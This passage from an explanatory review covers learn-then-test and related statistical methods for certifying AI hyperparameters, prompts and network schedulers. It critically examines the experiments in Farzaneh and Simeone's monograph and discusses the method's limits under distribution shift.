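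| 5% | 50 | 0.94 | 50 |
| 10% | 1,500 | 0.63 | 130 |
| 15% | wealth tends to shrink | 0.31 | 550 |

With μ = 1, a setting whose true error rate is 15% will probably never pass, although it meets the 20% target. The best μ depends on the true error rate, which the user does not know. Zecchin and colleagues therefore used strategies that adjust μ for each setting based on its past losses.

In the robot experiment, the adaptive strategies performed about equally well, and μ = 1 yielded the fewest reliable policies. The largest permitted bet, which would be disastrous in the table's example, did surprisingly well, probably because a policy's reward varied much less between episodes than a loss that is always 0 or 1. With 20 candidates, a policy that earned exactly 0.60 in every episode would need 180 episodes to reach a wealth of 200 with μ = 1, but only 104 with the largest bet (about 1.75).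 So a fixed μ that works well for one kind of loss can work poorly for another.

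## The case for certifying settings before deployment (2025–2026)

To certify settings, a team must set labelled examples aside, and the test may reject settings that are good enough. Simeone and his co-authors argue that certification is worthwhile despite these drawbacks. Simeone, Park and Zecchin (2025), in *Conformal Calibration*, address the operators of mobile networks, who run AI applications from outside vendors. An operator may be unable to inspect such an application but can adjust the settings the vendor exposes. Operators usually choose these settings by grid search, which tries every candidate, or by Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier scores to decide what to try next. *Conformal Calibration* calls both methods "best-effort" because neither guarantees that the chosen settings meet the operator's requirement.

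Farzaneh and Simeone develop the argument in their June 2026 monograph, starting with how luck affects the best calibration score. Suppose ten settings all have a true risk of 0.21, and a team scores each on a separate set of 500 examples. The lowest of the ten scores will be about 0.18 on average, which seems to satisfy a limit of 0.2 comfortably. More candidates make the problem worse, and more data reduce it.

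The proposed remedy is learn-then-test (LTT). *From Tuning to Guarantees*, the abstract of a 2025 NeurIPS tutorial, presents it as an addition to existing tuning tools. Farzaneh and Simeone stress that the certified setting may not be the best one and may still make errors.

### Comparisons with uncorrected tuning

The monograph compares LTT with uncorrected tuning in two main experiments, both with δ = 0.2. The first applied logistic regression to compressed images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. The 12 candidate settings combined three compression levels (5, 20 or 80 retained components) with four strengths of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Over 100 random splits into calibration and evaluation data, the setting chosen by tuning exceeded the 20% error limit in 53% of runs, compared with 3% for LTT. The second experiment used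 the 256 scheduler settings described earlier and a mean delay limit of 10 ms. Tuning exceeded this limit in 66% of runs and LTT in none.

On each split of the image experiment, LTT deploys either the setting that tuning would choose or nothing, so these gaps can't come from LTT finding better settings. LTT used the Hoeffding p-value, which falls as the empirical risk falls, so the setting with the lowest empirical risk passes whenever any setting passes. Farzaneh and Simeone then deployed the certified setting with the lowest empirical risk, which is the one tuning would choose from the same data.

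Whenever LTT certifies a setting, the two methods succeed or fail together. The drop from 53% to 3% must therefore come from splits in which tuning's choice missed the target and LTT certified nothing. This means LTT must have returned an empty set in at least half of the splits. The monograph does not state how it counts empty sets, but the conclusion is the same whether they count as successes or are left out.

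The set-up that produced the 53% figure is also unclear. In the monograph's table for one run with 10,000 calibration images, the four settings with 80 components had empirical risks of 0.161 to 0.163, and the other eight had risks of 0.201 or more. With that much data, the standard error is about 0.004, so tuning would almost always choose a setting with 80 components and meet the target. The 100 splits must have differed from this run in some way, but the text gives no calibration size for them.

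Smaller calibration sets alone would not explain the result. LTT needs about 1,350 images to certify an empirical risk of 0.161, and with that many, tuning would still rarely select one of the worse settings. With few enough images for tuning to select a worse setting half the time, LTT would almost never certify anything, so its failure rate would be close to zero instead of 3%. The monograph also shows images that the two methods' chosen classifiers labelled differently, which should not happen if both methods followed the stated rules on the same calibration data.

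The scheduling result raises a similar question. By the monograph's definition, tuning picks the setting with the lowest empirical delay, and LTT certifies that setting whenever it certifies any. If tuning's choice is truly too slow in 66% of splits, LTT can have certified that slow choice in only about 20% of splits, the rate that δ permits, so it must have certified nothing in roughly 46% or more. Alternatively, tuning may have optimised something other than delay. In a later example with the same scheduler, LTT deployed the certified setting with the highest reward, which is the scheduler's own performance score. If tuning also maximised reward, the two methods could have chosen different settings, and the comparison would be more informative.

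Abstention is still useful because an operator with a working scheduler can keep it when no new setting passes, whereas uncorrected tuning always selects one. But a fairer comparison would be with tuning followed by a check on fresh data, which neither experiment includes. Suppose a team has 2,000 examples and 12 candidates, with α and δ both 0.2. LTT with the simple p-value and the Bonferroni correction accepts empirical risks up to 0.168. If the team tunes on half the data and tests only the winner on the other half, it can accept up to 0.172, because a single test needs no correction. With 256 candidates, LTT's limit falls to 0.158, while the limit for the single test stays at 0.172.

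### When the cheapest setting wins

LTT can change which setting a team deploys when the team wants something other than the lowest risk, such as speed or a short prompt. Suppose a team wants the shortest prompt with a true error rate of at most 20% and has 1,000 calibration examples. Without a correction, it would take the shortest prompt with an empirical error rate of at most 20%. A prompt with a true rate of 21% meets that condition about 23% of the time. If there are ten such prompts with independent scores, at least one passes more than 90% of the time, and the team will deploy it if it is shorter than the reliable prompts. With 100 candidates and δ = 0.1, LTT would require an empirical rate of at most 14.1%, which a 21% prompt almost never achieves. The team would then deploy a longer prompt with more margin below the 20% limit.

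In *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees*, Park, Zecchin and Simeone (2025) sought the smallest compressed version of the language model Llama 3.1 8B that lost at most 10% in performance on trivia questions. They had 150 human-labelled examples. Over 500 repetitions, some versions chosen without a correction lost more than 10%, while those chosen by the certified methods stayed within the limit. The comparison shows the largest loss for each method after outliers were removed, so it does not show how often each method exceeded the limit.

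The monograph gives failure rates for a related problem, the information bottleneck, which involves compressing an input while keeping what matters for some target, as when a summary preserves a text's topic. The setting controls how much weight relevance gets against compression. Farzaneh and Simeone required a minimum level of relevance and chose the certified setting with the most compression. Over 100 calibration sets, tuning missed the requirement about 27% of the time and LTT about 7%, with δ = 0.1. The monograph does not specify the tuning rule used here.

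### Several requirements at once

A scheduler may have to keep delays low for two classes of user. LTT can handle this by computing a p-value for each requirement and using the largest. If a setting violates a requirement, the p-value for that requirement is rarely small, and the largest p-value is at least as big, so the test remains valid.

Testing every candidate this way often certifies very few. Pareto testing, which Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues introduced in 2023, first uses part of the calibration data to shorten the list. It drops a candidate if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, then ranks the rest by apparent reliability. It uses the remaining data for fixed sequence testing in that order. In the monograph's example, the mean delay had to stay below 10 ms for one class of user and 12 ms for another. When LTT was given only one of these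 requirements, the other delay exceeded its limit in more than 80% of runs. Pareto testing was given both requirements and kept both delays under control.

Reliability-graph Pareto testing, from 2025, replaces the single ranking with a graph that uses engineers' expectations about reliability. Farzaneh and Simeone (2025), in *Ensuring Reliability via Hyperparameter Selection*, give the example of network settings that use more energy and are therefore likely to achieve lower delays. Arrows run from these settings to those that use less energy. Testing starts with the settings expected to be most reliable and follows the arrows. A failure rules out everything further along that path, but testing continues on other paths, whereas fixed sequence testing would stop altogether. The method controls the FDR even if the engineers' expectations are wrong, though a bad graph can leave good settings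 untested.

In the main experiment, the candidates were 100 prompts for classifying film reviews as positive or negative with Llama 3 8B. The error rate had to be at most 0.2, and the researchers deployed the shortest certified prompt. They used 1,000 examples to build the graph and another 1,000 for testing. The prior knowledge came from GPT-4 Turbo's predictions of which prompt in each pair would work better. Over 100 splits, the graph method found shorter prompts than learn-then-test or ordinary Pareto testing, and all three methods kept the false discovery rate within the limit of 0.1.

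Like any FDR guarantee, this limit does not cover the single prompt that the team picks. This matters here because the graph is built on the assumption that shorter prompts are less reliable. FWER control would cover the chosen prompt, but would probably lead to longer prompts.

### Replacing some of the human labels

Labels for language-model outputs often require paid human judgement. A larger language model can act as a judge at much lower cost, but its verdicts may be biased. Park and colleagues combine the two sources in a method called R-AutoEval+. For each human-labelled example, they take a batch of unlabelled examples and compute

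ρ × (average judged loss on the batch) + true loss − ρ × (judged loss on the labelled example).

The number ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the method relies on the judge. The labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same distribution, so the two judged terms cancel on average, and the mean of the whole expression is the true risk however biased the judge is. With ρ = 1 and an accurate judge, the last two terms almost cancel each time, leaving an average over many examples, which varies less than a single loss. A poor judge adds noise instead. The expression replaces the loss in the betting scheme from adaptive LTT, with smaller maximum bets because it can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

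The team does not know the best ρ in advance, so the method divides the bettor's starting wealth among several values, including 0, at which the judge has no effect. Each share grows or shrinks through its own bets, and the total is the evidence that the setting is reliable. Park and colleagues describe this as reweighting the values after every example, which gives the same total. In a simulation with a true risk of 0.1 and a limit of 0.12, most of the wealth ended up near ρ = 0.9 when the judge was right 99% of the time, at about 0.5 when it was right 90% of the time, and at 0 when it was right 70% of the time.

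The main theorem shows that, as δ approaches zero, R-AutoEval+ needs on average no more human labels to certify a reliable setting than the better of two simpler methods, one that uses only human labels and one that fixes ρ at 1. This may not hold at ordinary values of δ. With ten equal shares, the total wealth can be as little as a tenth of what the best method alone would have reached. For a single candidate at δ = 0.1, the wealth must reach 10, so the best method might have to multiply its share by 100, which takes about twice as many labels. At δ = 0.000001, it takes only about 17% more labels. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the result needs a sufficiently small δ.

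The experiments used δ = 0.1. With 100 to 300 human labels, the method found smaller versions of Llama than either simpler method when the judge was good, and it matched the human-only method when heavy compression degraded the judge. In a second test, with 25 prompts and 200 human labels, it selected shorter prompts than both alternatives at every level of judge quality.

The monograph's own example is less convincing because Farzaneh and Simeone built the artificial judge from each setting's true risk, which no real judge could supply. At ρ = 1, the quantity that entered the bet was 10% observed loss and 90% true risk. In a test of 20 scheduler settings with 80 true labels, the method that relied fully on the judge certified 94% of the reliable settings, compared with 59% for the method that used true labels alone. R-AutoEval+ soon matched the method that relied fully on the judge.

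### Limits and replies

All these guarantees assume that the calibration data resemble the data in use. Suppose a classifier makes errors on 10% of daytime images and 40% of night images. If a fifth of the calibration images were taken at night, its risk is 16%, and it can pass at α = 0.2. If half of the images in use were taken at night, its risk is 25%, above the limit. Farzaneh and Simeone list such shifts as an open problem and note that they are common. Simeone and colleagues add that, in networks, a shift may also occur because two applications that passed separately interfere with each other when both run.

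Their reply is to keep calibrating after deployment. Online conformal prediction enlarges the next prediction set when the observed loss is above α and shrinks it when the loss is below α. Even if conditions change arbitrarily, the average loss ends up at or below α, apart from a gap that shrinks to zero over time. In a simulation of choosing radio beams, the method met its target over 10,000 steps. It requires regular feedback on the loss and a threshold that can be adjusted to reliably reduce it, which a choice among prompts lacks. A good long-run average can also include periods of high loss.

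A guarantee on the average also allows poor results on particular inputs or groups. Farzaneh and Simeone mention that a team could also control the risk within each group. The same test would work, but each group needs its own data. A group that makes up 5% of 1,000 calibration examples has 50 examples. With α = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the simple p-value allows at most two errors among those 50, even for a single candidate. For individual inputs, Simeone and colleagues describe a version of online calibration whose threshold depends on the input. It produced smaller sets of beams but still targeted an average over time.

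The loss must also capture the harm. A chatbot certified for factual accuracy could still give dangerous advice. Quantile requirements and multiple objectives help only with harms that the team has thought to measure. The failure probability is also easy to misread. Simeone and colleagues illustrate LTT with the goal of keeping the probability that latency exceeds 1 ms to at most 0.00001. In LTT, however, the failure probability describes how often unrepresentative calibration data lead the test to certify a setting that misses its target, not how often a packet is late. To limit late packets to one in 100,000, a team would have to define the loss as lateness and set α to 0.00001. Even if no packets were late, it would then need about 230,000 independent observations to certify one setting at δ = 0.1.

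The candidate list may contain nothing safe. LTT should then return an empty set, but it can also do so when good settings exist and there are too few data to confirm them. Farzaneh and Simeone acknowledge that the method does not show why a setting fails or how to improve it. Some problems have a safe default. *Neuromorphic Split Computing with Wake-Up Radios* (2024), a design for low-power wireless devices, falls back on a setting whose prediction set always contains the true label. Prompts have no equivalent, and when none passed, Park and colleagues used the longest one, which is a sensible guess but has no certificate. A team that instead writes new prompts after seeing the results needs fresh calibration data, because the old data have influenced the candidates.
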